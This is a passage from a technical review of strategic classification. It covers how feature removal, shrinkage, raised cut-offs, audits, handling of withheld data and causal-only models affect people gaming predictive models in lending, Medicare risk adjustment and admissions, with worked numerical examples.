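| 10 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.407 |

A single shrinkage level does almost as well as separate weights at k = 1, but worse than removing x at k = 10. The lender then needs a large λ to control the gaming of x, and this also shrinks the weight on z, which nobody can fake, to 0.14, compared with 0.44 under separate weights.

In the bound, removing x at k = 10 gives a relief from gaming of 0.407 and a predictive loss of 0.5, so the error is 0.093 above the benchmark. Keeping both features avoids the predictive loss, but the mismatch adds 0.176 to the error. The two options are equally good at a k of about 6.3.

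### When a very gameable feature can stay

One example in Kaur and colleagues has four uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. Two form a gameable pair, each with a true weight of 1.2. The other two have true weights of 1.0 and 0.9 and a gameability of 0.6. The table shows the error calculated from the formula for two versions of the pair with the same average gameability, using the best λ for each and leaving out the unavoidable error.

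| Features retained | Pair with gameability 4 and 4 | Pair with gameability 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| All but the more gameable of the pair | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Neither of the pair | 3.31 | 3.31 |

For the equal pair, the middle row covers dropping either member. The designer should keep both members of that pair, although they are almost seven times as gameable as the other features. When the pair is uneven, the designer should drop only the more gameable member.

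The example also shows why an institution has to choose the features and the shrinkage together. Without shrinkage, keeping all four features when the pair is equal would give an error of about 159, and the best set would leave out both members of the pair. A designer who picked the features first and tuned λ afterwards would therefore discard a pair worth keeping.

When the law or institutional rules prevent a designer from dropping features, Kaur and colleagues suggest audits and stricter reporting requirements, which can make the most gameable features harder to fake. If that makes the features more equally gameable, a single shrinkage level works better.

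### When a substitute should take over

Removal works better when a less gameable feature carries much of the same signal. In another of their examples, the most predictive of four features has a gameability of 8. A second feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it and a gameability of 1.5, and the other two are less gameable still. The best design drops the most predictive feature, which loses only about 4% of the variation that the full set can predict.

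The best substitute for a gameable feature may add nothing to a model that already has that feature. Kaur and colleagues also try a version in which the substitute's true weight is zero for this reason. As the two features become more correlated and the gameable one becomes easier to fake, the best design switches from keeping all four features to dropping the gameable one. A designer who had already deleted every feature with a weight near zero would no longer have the substitute.

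### Searching for the best set

Checking every set of features is practical only for small models, because even thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Kaur and colleagues therefore use a shortcut in their search procedure.

1. The designer sets a maximum number of features and picks a value of λ.
2. Instead of being simply in or out, each feature gets an inclusion score between 0 and 1, and the scores may add up to no more than the maximum number. A lower score means heavier shrinkage, and a score of 0 removes the feature. The computer looks for the scores that give the lowest error after gaming.
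3. The designer keeps the features with the highest scores, up to the maximum, and refits the model by ordinary ridge regression.
4. The computer tries adding, dropping or swapping one feature at a time, makes the change that lowers the error most, and repeats this until no single change helps.
5. The designer repeats the search for other values of λ and picks the best result.

The procedure always stops, but it can miss a better set that differs from its result by several features. In 30 artificial problems with 18 features, of which the model could use at most five, it found the best set and λ every time. Stopping after step 3 found them in only 18 of the 30 problems. A simpler method, which adds the most helpful feature at each stage and then makes the same one-feature changes, succeeded in 29, so the inclusion scores made little difference on problems of this size. Shrinkage mattered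 more, since the best possible set without it had a median error 34% higher than the best set with it.

The procedure needs an estimate of K, including any links between the costs of moving different features. Few institutions have one.

### When the manipulation costs are unknown

Kaur and colleagues illustrate this problem with two features whose correlation is 0.98. The outcome depends only on the first, whose gameability is between 0.5 and 2.5. The designer's best guess is 1.5. The second feature is a substitute with a known gameability of 0.5. The table gives each rule's worst error over the first feature's range of possible gameability, again excluding unavoidable error.

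| Rule | Weight on uncertain feature | Weight on substitute | Change to intercept | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the intercept only | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Drop the uncertain feature | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.270 |
| Ridge on both features | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Drop the uncertain feature and shrink the substitute | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Drop the uncertain feature and correct the intercept | 0 | 0.98 | −0.48 | 0.040 |
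| Keep a small weight and correct the intercept | 0.25 | 0.74 | −0.36 | 0.026 |

The true inflation may be 1 higher or lower than the designer's guess, so correcting only the intercept can leave a squared error as large as 1. Ridge regression on both features reduces the weight on the one whose gameability is uncertain, so a wrong guess causes less error. Dropping that feature makes its gameability irrelevant, and shrinking the weight on the substitute then limits how much people game it.

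The last two rows are not in the paper, but they follow from the same error formula. The designer knows how gameable the substitute is, so they can subtract its inflation exactly, leaving only the predictive loss of 0.04. The lowest worst-case error of any linear rule, 0.026, comes from also keeping a weight of about 0.25 on the uncertain feature. Intercept correction does badly in the original comparison because it leaves full weight on a feature whose gameability is unknown. Removal is still a good choice here because it achieves nearly all of the possible improvement without any estimate for that feature.

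### The simulated Medicare study

Kaur and colleagues tested the proposal to drop Medicare's ten most intensely coded diagnosis groups by simulating 5,000 beneficiaries. Their software was based on a national health survey in which people reported their own conditions and had no reason to exaggerate them. Only 30 of the formula's 115 condition codes occurred in the simulated data, partly because the survey's privacy rules exclude rare combinations. Six of the ten intensely coded groups were present.

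The best design used 20 codes and included some of those six groups. A design with 25 codes did almost as well, and it kept all six groups and dropped five other codes. Its error after gaming was about 40% lower than that of ridge regression on all 30 codes, and it also did better than a model that excluded the intensely coded groups.

How heavily insurers code a diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to whether the formula should drop it, at least in this simulation. The evidence for keeping all six groups is weaker, because the 20-code design left some of them out and had slightly lower error.

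Much of the study is assumed rather than observed. The researchers generated each person's costs from the formula's published weights plus random noise, and they assumed quadratic manipulation costs. Insurers in the simulation respond by raising every patient's codes by the same fractions, although a real patient either has a diagnosis on record or does not.

They also had to construct K, because nobody has measured how easily insurers can add each code. They based it on published differences in coding, then cut the extra gameability of the ten groups to a quarter, because the unadjusted figures would almost automatically have favoured excluding those groups. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but the finding that the groups can stay depends partly on a number the researchers picked.

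The researchers used the same K to choose the design and to evaluate it. The options they searched included keeping all 30 codes and excluding the six groups, so a successful search was bound to do at least as well as either. The ranking therefore mostly confirms that the search worked, though the size of the improvement is informative. Because the simulated insurers all game equally well, lowering the intercept would have removed the harm without dropping any codes.

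### Where ordinary penalties go wrong

Analysts already use ridge regression and LASSO to stop models from fitting noise. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) examines how well these penalties work against gaming.

The usual regression penalties have the right form to counter gaming in two special cases. If every feature has the same quadratic manipulation cost c, gaming raises each person's score by the sum of the squared weights divided by c, and ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. If costs instead rise extremely steeply with how far a feature is moved, the increase approaches the sum of the absolute weights, which LASSO penalises.

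The remaining coefficients may still be the wrong size. An analyst normally chooses λ by testing accuracy on clean data, which doesn't reflect gaming. In the running example, x predicts perfectly on clean data, so an analyst with plenty of clean data would set λ to 0. At k = 1, the best value after gaming is about 0.57.

An analyst can also choose a penalty that is too small from society's point of view. When everyone games equally well, the analyst can correct the intercept without losing accuracy, and so has no reason to discourage gaming. But people still spend money and effort on gaming, even though the correction cancels their gains. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that a planner who took that money and effort into account would choose a larger penalty λ.

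The form of the penalty is wrong if the difficulty of gaming a feature depends on the percentage change in its value. For example, a large firm may find it as easy as a small firm to overstate its revenue by 10%. Suppose the correct weight on true revenue is 1, and firms overstate their revenue by a fraction b/2 when the model gives it a weight of b. At a weight of 1, a firm with a revenue of 10 reports 15, and a firm with a revenue of 2 reports 3. Their scores are too high by 5 and 1, so changing the intercept can't correct both.

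Lowering the weight to 0.732 gives each firm the score it should get, because both firms then overstate their revenue by 36.6%, and 0.732 × 1.366 is 1. The right reduction depends on each feature's weight and manipulation cost, and a common penalty doesn't account for either. Hennessy and Goodhart conclude that standard penalties are inappropriate for costs of this kind.

Sometimes no weight gives a feature the effect on the score that the designer needs. If debts count against a firm, the firm understates them, and a heavier weight makes it understate them more. With the same costs as in the revenue example, no weight can lower the score by more than 0.5 per unit of true debt, so a designer who needs a reduction of 1 per unit cannot get it by changing the weight.

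Their general remedy is to compare weights by the behaviour each would cause, as in the Kenya method. This works for either kind of cost, but the analyst has to know the costs.

Hennessy and Goodhart also find that averaging two different models reduces what people spend on gaming. Suppose two features carry identical information and are equally gameable, and a model puts a weight of 0.5 on each. Dropping one and putting a weight of 1 on the other loses no signal but doubles the inflation, because 1² is twice 0.5² + 0.5². A small predictive loss is therefore a good reason to drop a feature only if the features that replace it are harder to game.

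### When a richer model does worse

Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, prove that a designer who moves first and can predict how people will respond never does worse with more features or a more flexible model. They show that this guarantee can fail when the designer does not move first.

In one example, people all shift their features by the same amount, and the designer then fits a model to the shifted data. The simpler model uses two features, and the richer one adds a curved function of them. The richer model fits better for any given shift, but people who expect it choose a shift of about 3.4, compared with 1 for the simpler model. As a result, the designer's squared error is 78% of the outcome's variance with the richer model and 50% with the simpler one. Neither model has an intercept, which would have absorbed the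 shift completely, so the example proves that a richer model can predict worse once people respond to it, but not that this is common.

In another example, some people submit random data in protest if a model uses features they don't want it to use. Suppose a model without those features gets a yes-or-no prediction wrong for 10% of people. If more than 20% of people would protest this way, a model with the features must do worse, because its prediction will be wrong for half of them even if it is perfect on everyone else.

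Handina and Mazumdar also study games in which the two sides keep adapting to each other and neither can commit. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the designer can gain by restricting its own model if some other outcome would be better for the designer and no worse for the other side. In the running example with k = 1, a lender that keeps retraining settles at an error of 0.205. If it first caps the weight on x at 0.5, retraining settles at 0.1875, the same error as with full commitment. Removing x altogether is too strong a restriction and raises the error to 0.5. The theorem guarantees that some restriction helps, but finding it requires knowing how people respond.

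### Conditions that favour removal

A designer who knows how people will respond, can set every weight separately and cares only about accuracy has nothing to gain from removing a feature. Removal can be the better choice in these conditions:

- **A less gameable substitute exists.** The remaining features carry nearly all of the signal, and they stay harder to game after they have gained weight.
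- **The designer has only one shrinkage level.** If the feature is far more gameable than the rest, the shrinkage needed to control it ruins the weights on the others.
- **The feature's gameability is very uncertain.** A designer who badly underestimates it can do worse by keeping the feature than by dropping it.
- **People game the feature just as much at a small weight.** A weight low enough to be safe then adds too little accuracy to justify collecting the data.
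- **The designer keeps retraining and the weights never settle.** Whenever the weight on the feature swings high, the error can far exceed the error after removal.
- **Using the feature makes people corrupt their other data.** The damage to the other features can outweigh what this one adds.
- **Gaming wastes a lot of effort.** Even a rule that predicts well may cost the people it scores more than its extra accuracy is worth.

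## Yes-or-no decisions: raising the cut-off or checking the claim

In the standard theory of yes-or-no decisions, people fake just enough to reach the cut-off, and only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of faking.

Hardt and colleagues propose raising the cut-off by the most that anyone would fake. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 10. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant and faking costs 0.5 a point, so people will fake up to 2 points. If the cut-off is 10, everyone with a true score of at least 8 gets a loan. Raising it to 12 limits loans to people with a true score of at least 10, as the lender wants, but those with true scores between 10 and 12 now have to fake to get the loan they deserve.

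With a cut-off of 12, the lender wrongly rejects applicants with true scores between 10 and 12 who don't fake. An applicant with a true score of 11 fails if they are honest or haven't heard about the rule. If true scores are evenly spread, 12 is the most accurate cut-off as long as more than half of applicants would fake. If fewer than half would, the lender should leave the cut-off at 10.

### Cut-offs with several features

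Hardt and colleagues extend the method to several features by giving every combination of features a single price. Moving to a more expensive combination costs the difference in price, and moving to a cheaper one is free. The designer then uses the price as the score:

1. The designer calculates the price of each person's features in clean data.
2. For each possible cut-off, the designer subtracts what acceptance is worth, which shows who would get in after faking, and counts the mistakes.
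3. The designer publishes the cut-off with the fewest mistakes.

This works because anyone who fakes will choose whichever accepted combination is easiest to fake. Who gets in therefore depends only on how hard that combination is to fake, however complicated the rest of the rule is.

The assumption about the effort or money needed to change features is a strong one. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, for any two combinations of features, it implies that moving from one to the other takes neither in at least one direction, and calls this unrealistic. A student cannot, for example, effortlessly raise a test score by giving up some extracurricular activities. Hardt and colleagues prove that without such restrictions, no efficient algorithm can always get very close to the best rule, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

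On the Brazilian spam reviews, their method beat a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs of gaming were partly wrong. When *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced the experiment with a different mix of costs, the accuracy of a model that ignored gaming fell from 81% to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

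### The burden on qualified people

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted. The table gives the burden in the lending example, assuming true scores are evenly spread between 0 and 20.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people approved (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
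|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 11 | 5% | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0% | 0.1 |

In total, applicants spend the same amount on faking in all three cases. The people who fake at a cut-off of 10 are unqualified, with true scores between 8 and 10, while those who fake at a cut-off of 12 are all qualified.

Milli and colleagues prove that a designer can improve on the naive cut-off's accuracy only by increasing the social burden, provided that looking more qualified takes increasing effort and looking less qualified takes none. The most accurate cut-off imposes a larger burden than any compromise between it and the naive one. Milli and colleagues expect the right choice in practice to be one of these compromises. In the example, raising the cut-off from 10 to 11 eliminates half the errors while imposing only a quarter of the full burden, because it affects fewer qualified people and each has less to make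 up. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* similarly found that adding a mild penalty to training improved outcomes for the people being classified, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Removing the score would spare qualified applicants the burden of faking, but some of them would no longer get loans. At a cut-off of 12, that burden averages 0.1 per qualified applicant, and a loan is worth 1. So if nobody can fake the remaining features, removal makes qualified applicants better off as a group only if the new model wrongly rejects fewer than 10% of them.

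The two policies also hurt different people. A higher cut-off most hurts those who only just qualify, and someone with a true score of 10 spends as much to get the loan as it is worth. Removing the feature hurts people whose creditworthiness doesn't show in the other features.

### When faking costs some people more

Faking is often easier for people with more money, time or information. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan give the example of American college applicants who can afford to take test preparation courses and retake the exam (*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, 2018).

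Suppose half of the lender's applicants pay 0.5 per point to fake and the other half pay 1. The second group can fake only 1 point, so the right cut-off is 12 for the first group and 11 for the second. A lender can rarely use separate cut-offs, especially if the law protects one of the groups from discrimination. If it uses a single cut-off of 11.5, it approves unqualified people in the first group with true scores from 9.5 to 10 and rejects qualified people in the second with true scores from 10 to 10.5.

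Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible cut-off makes errors in these directions, which favour the people who can fake more easily. In the example, the total number of errors is the same for every cut-off between 11 and 12, so the lender's choice only determines which group bears them. If each extra point takes more effort or money to fake at higher scores, the most accurate cut-off is the higher one, at least when the groups are equally large, their true scores are evenly spread and one group always needs a fixed multiple of what the other needs to fake the same points. All the errors then fall on the disadvantaged group. Milli and colleagues also find that the gap between the groups' burdens widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

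Subsidising the disadvantaged group's faking costs can leave both groups worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, scores run from 0 to 1 and people in the disadvantaged group qualify with a true score of at least 0.3. Without a subsidy, the designer's best cut-off is about 0.40, and it makes no mistakes about this group. With a subsidy, its best policy is to pay 44% of the group's faking costs and raise the cut-off to about 0.55. It then rejects group members with true scores between 0.3 and 0.348, and those who still get in pay more than before despite the subsidy. The other group also loses, because the higher cut-off excludes its unqualified members and makes faking more expensive for the rest. The designer could prevent this by committing to keep its decisions the same after introducing the subsidy.

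Hu and colleagues also construct cases in which the designer and both groups would prefer that nobody could fake their features. This is a reason to make a feature harder to fake rather than remove it, because the designer would keep the information it provides.

### Unknown costs and undecided cases

A lender that raises its cut-off has to know how many points applicants will add by faking. If faking actually costs 0.4 a point, applicants can add 2.5 points, and a cut-off of 12 admits some unqualified people. If it costs 1 a point, the same cut-off rejects qualified people with true scores between 10 and 11.

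Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study designers who can choose a rule only once and cannot learn from people's responses. They propose listing all the plausible costs and choosing the rule whose worst error across them is smallest. If the lender knows only that the cost is between 0.4 and 1, this method gives a cut-off of 11.75, which misclassifies at most 3.75% of applicants. The naive cut-off of 10 could misclassify 12.5%.

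With several features, a small mistake about costs can reduce accuracy much more. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different sets of costs of the kind they study, there is some population for which a rule that is perfect under either set is no better than a coin toss under the other. They constructed that population as a worst case, so the result rules out a general guarantee but does not show that such failures are common.

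A designer can also send close cases for manual review. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, prove that this option never increases the designer's loss if used optimally, because the designer is free not to use it. In their main example, true scores are evenly spread from −2 to 2 and people above 0 are qualified. Suppose people can fake up to 1 point and each review counts as 0.3 of a mistake in the designer's loss. Without reviews, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes a passing score, so the designer is wrong about a quarter of people. If the designer instead reviews everyone whose reported score is between −1 and 1, no unqualified person can reach the approved range, and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

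But this comparison keeps the cut-off at 0. Raising it to 1 would eliminate the errors without any reviews, so abstention is mainly useful to a designer who cannot move the cut-off. Under either policy, qualified people between 0 and 1 have to fake to get approved.

Abstention can also increase gaming when faking is easy. If people can fake up to 3 points, abstention halves the number of unqualified people who fake, but those who do have to fake more points, so the total amount of faking by unqualified people rises by 25%.

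### Checking what applicants report

Raising a cut-off accepts that people will fake, whereas verification tries to stop them. Lenders verify incomes, tax authorities audit returns, and Medicare's rule on unlinked chart reviews works in a similar way. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add such checks to the theory by giving each fakeable feature its own audit rate. For an applicant, the price of faking a feature becomes

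price of faking = movement cost + probability of detection × loss if caught

In their example, a loan applicant is one point short of the cut-off. The applicant can make up the point by raising their income or earning a credential, or by faking their income or assets. Getting the loan is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so an applicant whose fake the lender detects ends up 2 worse off than one who gets the loan.

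| Way to gain the point | Movement cost | Price at a 5% audit rate | Price at a 40% audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes the assets at a 5% audit rate but earns the credential at 40%. Whether a feature is gameable depends on both the feature and how the institution checks it.

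An audit rate of 40% is more than the lender needs. Faking assets saves the applicant 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so a 20% chance of losing 2 cancels the gain. For income, a 15% chance is enough. The lender has to audit both, because if it checks only assets, the applicant will fake income instead. If the honest alternatives cost more than the loan is worth, audits make the applicant give up rather than improve.

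Checking claims can also spare qualified people from having to fake. In the earlier cut-off example, suppose the penalty for getting caught is again 2. The lender could then leave the cut-off at 10 and deter everyone below it from faking by auditing half of all claims. If it audited only 25%, people with true scores between 9 and 10 would still fake, because they need so few extra points. Combining audits with a cut-off of 12 would be a mistake, since the lender would be punishing qualified people for faking that its own rule required.

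These results assume that applicants know the audit rates and that a large fake is no easier to detect than a small one. If large fakes are easier to detect, applicants may spread small fakes over several features. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti test the model in simulations, not on real applicants.

### How auditing lets a feature back into the model

Giving a feature more weight increases the reward for faking it, but audits can offset that increase. If audits are frequent enough that nobody gains from faking the feature, it stays as informative as it is in clean data, and the designer can weight it accordingly.

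The benefit is greatest when the feature has a maximum value that fakers can reach. Suppose 40% of applicants are qualified and have the top mark on a test. The other 60% have the bottom mark and no honest way to qualify, but they can fake the top mark for 0.3. The lender cannot demand more than the top mark, so raising the cut-off does not help. Without audits or other features, the lender does best by rejecting everyone, which is the right decision for 60% of applicants.

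If the penalty for getting caught is again 2, a 35% audit rate makes faking unprofitable, because the expected loss of 0.7 cancels the gain of 1 − 0.3. If the audits make no mistakes, the lender judges everyone correctly. Audits add much less if the feature's scale has no maximum and the lender can raise the cut-off instead.

### Why the best audit leaves some gaming

In the test example, everyone stops faking at the same audit rate. In reality, some people lose less than others if they get caught, so a higher audit rate is needed to deter them.

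Suppose that faking saves each would-be faker 0.4, and that their losses if caught are evenly spread between 1 and 5. Deterring all of them is worth 1 to the lender, and raising the audit rate costs 0.25 for every ten percentage points.

| Audit rate | Fakers deterred | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0 |
| 20% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 100% | 0 |

The best audit rate is 20%. The quarter who still game the model at that rate are those with the least to lose. Raising it to 40% would deter them too, but the extra audits would cost twice what that is worth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that some remaining gaming is not evidence that an audit has failed.

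This calculation counts only the fakers the lender deters. If it also counts those the lender catches, the best audit rate can be higher or lower. Finding the best set of audit rates becomes computationally very hard when the inspection budget is fixed and there are many features that different people can fake, because deterring a person requires making every way they could fake unprofitable.

### False accusations

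Audits sometimes flag honest people. In the test example, suppose the lender wrongly flags an honest applicant a tenth as often as it catches a faker. At a 35% audit rate, it flags 3.5% of qualified applicants and makes the right decision for 98.6% of all applicants. If it audits everyone, it flags 10% of qualified applicants and its accuracy falls to 96%, because the 35% rate already deters the fakers and the extra audits only add wrong flags. If wrong flags were more common, heavy auditing could stop qualified people from applying.

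Too little auditing is worse in this example. At a 30% audit rate, every unqualified applicant still fakes, and the lender makes the right decision on only 57% of applicants, fewer than if it rejected everyone.

The lender can deter people equally well with different combinations of audits and penalties. A 7% chance of losing 10 deters as much as a 35% chance of losing 2. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm not bearing the harm of false accusations will prefer heavy penalties and few checks, because checks cost money. If that harm grows faster than the penalty, society is better off with milder penalties and more checks.

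### Withholding information

People can also game a model by withholding information, without reporting anything false. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) discuss American college applicants who take two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better result. The college cannot tell them apart from applicants who took only one test. Hiding a score takes no effort or money, so the college cannot solve this by raising the cut-off as in the earlier example.

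In their example, applicants may have taken the SAT, the ACT or both, and each score is high or low. If everyone reported honestly, the best rule would accept applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score, 60% of whom are qualified, and reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, 30% of whom are qualified. But the second group can hide their SAT scores and look like the first, which raises the rule's error from 25% to 30%.

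The best rule that accounts for applicants hiding scores has an error of 27.5%. It accepts exactly the applicants who report a high SAT score and ignores the ACT. Removing the ACT is therefore the best response here, but it excludes people who took only the ACT and did well.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also tested models on four sets of credit data, after deleting 20% of the values at random to represent information that was genuinely missing. The ordinary model filled each gap with a typical value, which gave people with worse values a reason to hide them. In the robust model, a missing value counted as zero and a reported value never counted for less, so nobody could gain by hiding anything. The table gives the accuracy of both models when they used all the features, with the features divided into categories. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

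| Data | Ordinary model, honest reporting | Ordinary model, after withholding | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants report honestly, the robust model performs at most 3 percentage points worse than an ordinary model. If applicants hide whatever hurts them, the ordinary model loses between 9 and 28 points, although the simulation assumes they always know what to hide.

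If nobody had a legitimate reason for missing data, the designer could reject anyone who left something out. When some people do have real gaps in their records, such as immigrants without a credit history, a robust model may disadvantage them. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, because if a model accepted people who reported nothing, anyone could be accepted by withholding their data.

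## Keeping only the features that cause the outcome

Instead of auditing claims, a designer can try to use only features that people cannot change without also changing the outcome. This means keeping features that cause the outcome and dropping those that only correlate with it, however well they predict on clean data.

Suppose a school wants to predict pupils' scores on a final test. It knows how much each pupil studies and how many books the family owns. The smallest diagram that shows the difference between these features has three arrows:

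- studying → test score
- family background → test score
- family background → books at home

An arrow means that changing the thing on the left changes the thing on the right. Books predict test scores because both depend on family background, which the school cannot observe. Studying more raises the test score, but buying books does not, because no arrow runs from books to the score.

An ordinary regression would still give books some weight. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) explains that a regression gives weight to visible features that correlate with hidden causes, which backfires when people change only those features.

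### Rewarding effort that improves the outcome

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) use a classroom example to show how a rule can favour real effort. A pupil can study, cheat on a test or copy homework, and the teacher sees only the test and homework marks. Suppose a unit of effort spent cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and a unit spent studying adds 2 to each.

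If the grade depends on only one of the two marks, cheating or copying raises it more than studying does. But if the grade is the average of the two marks, a unit of studying adds 2 points, while a unit of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as each mark counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

If the teacher dropped homework because pupils can copy it, only the test would count, and cheating on the test would earn 3 points while studying would earn 2. Removing one gameable feature would make pupils game the other, because studying would no longer earn points on both.

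Reweighting the marks does not help if faking is much easier than studying. If a unit of studying added only 1 point to each mark, a pupil could get the same marks with two-thirds of a unit of effort, split equally between cheating and copying. No rule that rewards higher marks could then make the pupil study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such rule can produce the effort the designer wants, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

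The teacher must know how much each kind of effort adds to each mark, and pupils must understand the grading. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who do not fully understand the rule or what causes what.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that makes people improve is at least as hard as working out what causes what. They imagine a procedure that takes data and a measure of how hard it is for people to change their features, and either returns a rule that leads to improvement or reports that none exists.

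In the software example, suppose a researcher does not know whether open-source work causes engineering skill or the reverse. The researcher runs the procedure with skill as the outcome, assuming that people can change only their open-source work. The procedure will find a rule that leads people to improve their skill if the work causes skill, and will report failure if skill causes the work, because no such rule then exists. Either way, the researcher learns the direction of causation, and can repeat the procedure for every link to recover the whole causal diagram.

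The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, people can raise the effect by changing the cause. It does not rule out good incentives, because a designer can find causes by experiment, though generally not from records alone.

The theorem also does not imply that a good rule must use only causes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the rule rewards only an effect of the outcome, yet people improve because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. An exam can work this way if learning the material is the easiest way to get a better mark.

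### Learning causes from people's responses

A designer who does not know the causes may be able to learn them by watching how people respond. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university that finds that school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If it gives cars a lot of weight, families will rent expensive ones for the visit day. Cars will then predict success less well, and the university will reduce their weight when it refits its model. Weight on grades makes applicants work harder at school, which also helps them at university, so grades keep their weight after the refit.

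Bechavod and colleagues prove that in a linear model, refitting to all the data so far brings the weight on each feature close to its true effect, provided that enough people have changed that feature. Refitting doesn't reveal the effects of features nobody changes. In one of their examples, applicants to a university start out identical, and the true effects of two features are 1 and 2. The initial rule favours the weaker feature, so everyone changes only that one. If the university then picks the smallest weights that fit the data, it gives the stronger feature a weight of 0. Nobody has a reason to change that feature, so the university never discovers that it matters more.

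Their solution is to put a large weight on untested features so that people try changing them. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) takes this further by choosing rules mainly to provoke informative responses. An institution that did this would base real decisions on features that may turn out to be irrelevant.

The method also requires people to make real changes. If applicants cheat in their exams, their grades rise but their later performance does not, and the university could wrongly conclude that grades have no effect.

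### Objections to using only causes

In the running example, keeping only causes would discard all the predictive signal. Phone habits, x, and the repayment record, z, both reflect creditworthiness, but changing either does not make an applicant more creditworthy. The lender would have to drop both and give everyone the average score, for an error of 1. When k = 1, dropping only x gives an error of 0.5, and the best hardened model has an error of 0.19.

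People can also fake causal features. A higher income makes a loan easier to repay, but an applicant can report a higher income by earning more or by forging a payslip, and the lender can't tell which without an audit. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that calling a visible feature causal or non-causal is sometimes meaningless, because people change it through hidden actions, only some of which affect the outcome.

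Designers often do not know which features cause the outcome. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) avoids sorting features into causes and non-causes by assuming that the relation between features and outcome stays the same after people respond. But this is itself a strong causal assumption. In the school example, it would mean that if a family bought books, its child would then have the same prospects as children who grew up with them.

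### When a causal-only model predicts best

Góis and colleagues study when dropping features that are only correlated with the outcome improves accuracy after people respond to the model. Their diagram has the same arrows as the school's. People respond as in the standard theory of yes-or-no decisions, with a budget equal to what acceptance is worth to them. Any change to the causal feature is real, so it can change the outcome.

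In one of their examples, put in school terms, the amount pupils study is evenly spread from −1 to 1. Half of the pupils have a supportive family and will pass the test if they study at least −0.5, while the others need at least 0. The number of books is evenly spread from −1 to 1 for pupils without support and from 0 to 2 for those with it. Changing either feature by one unit takes the same effort.

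The table gives the error of the best linear rule at each budget, calculated from these assumptions.

| Budget | Rule may use studying and books | Rule may use only studying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.33 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Books indicate family support, so they help prediction when pupils can change little. Once the budget reaches a third, the best linear rule ignores books and accepts every pupil whose study level is at least 0. At a budget of 0.5, every pupil who starts between −0.5 and 0 studies enough to reach the cut-off, and so passes with or without family support.

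Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the hidden cause matters only within a limited range and people's budgets let them move beyond that range, a demanding rule based only on causal features makes no errors, even if those budgets later grow.

The naive rule uses both features. At a budget of 0.5, its error rises from 7.7% to 16.2%. It accepts 87% of pupils, compared with 75% under the causal-only rule, and nearly a fifth of those it accepts fail. It performs poorly because many pupils without family support reach its cut-off by studying less than they need to pass. Fake books don't cause these errors, because reaching the cut-off by studying more uses less of a pupil's budget than buying books.

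The causal-only rule makes no errors because we assume that all the extra studying is real. If pupils could fake it, for instance with false study logs, the same cut-off would wrongly accept 12.5% of them at a budget of 0.5.

Pupils may be better off under the causal-only rule too. In this example a place is worth 0.5, and the average pupil prefers the causal-only rule if the harm from getting in and then failing is more than about 0.43. Milli and colleagues found that more accurate rules burden the people they score, but in their setting people could not improve.

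### When it loses

The causal-only rule still makes errors if the hidden cause matters at every level of studying or if chance affects the result. For this case, Góis and colleagues compare the log loss of models fitted to clean data. The causal-only model's loss after people respond cannot exceed the uncertainty in the hidden cause plus the uncertainty that remains in the outcome. A model that uses every feature has no such limit, because people can fake some features and lead it to make a confident but wrong forecast.

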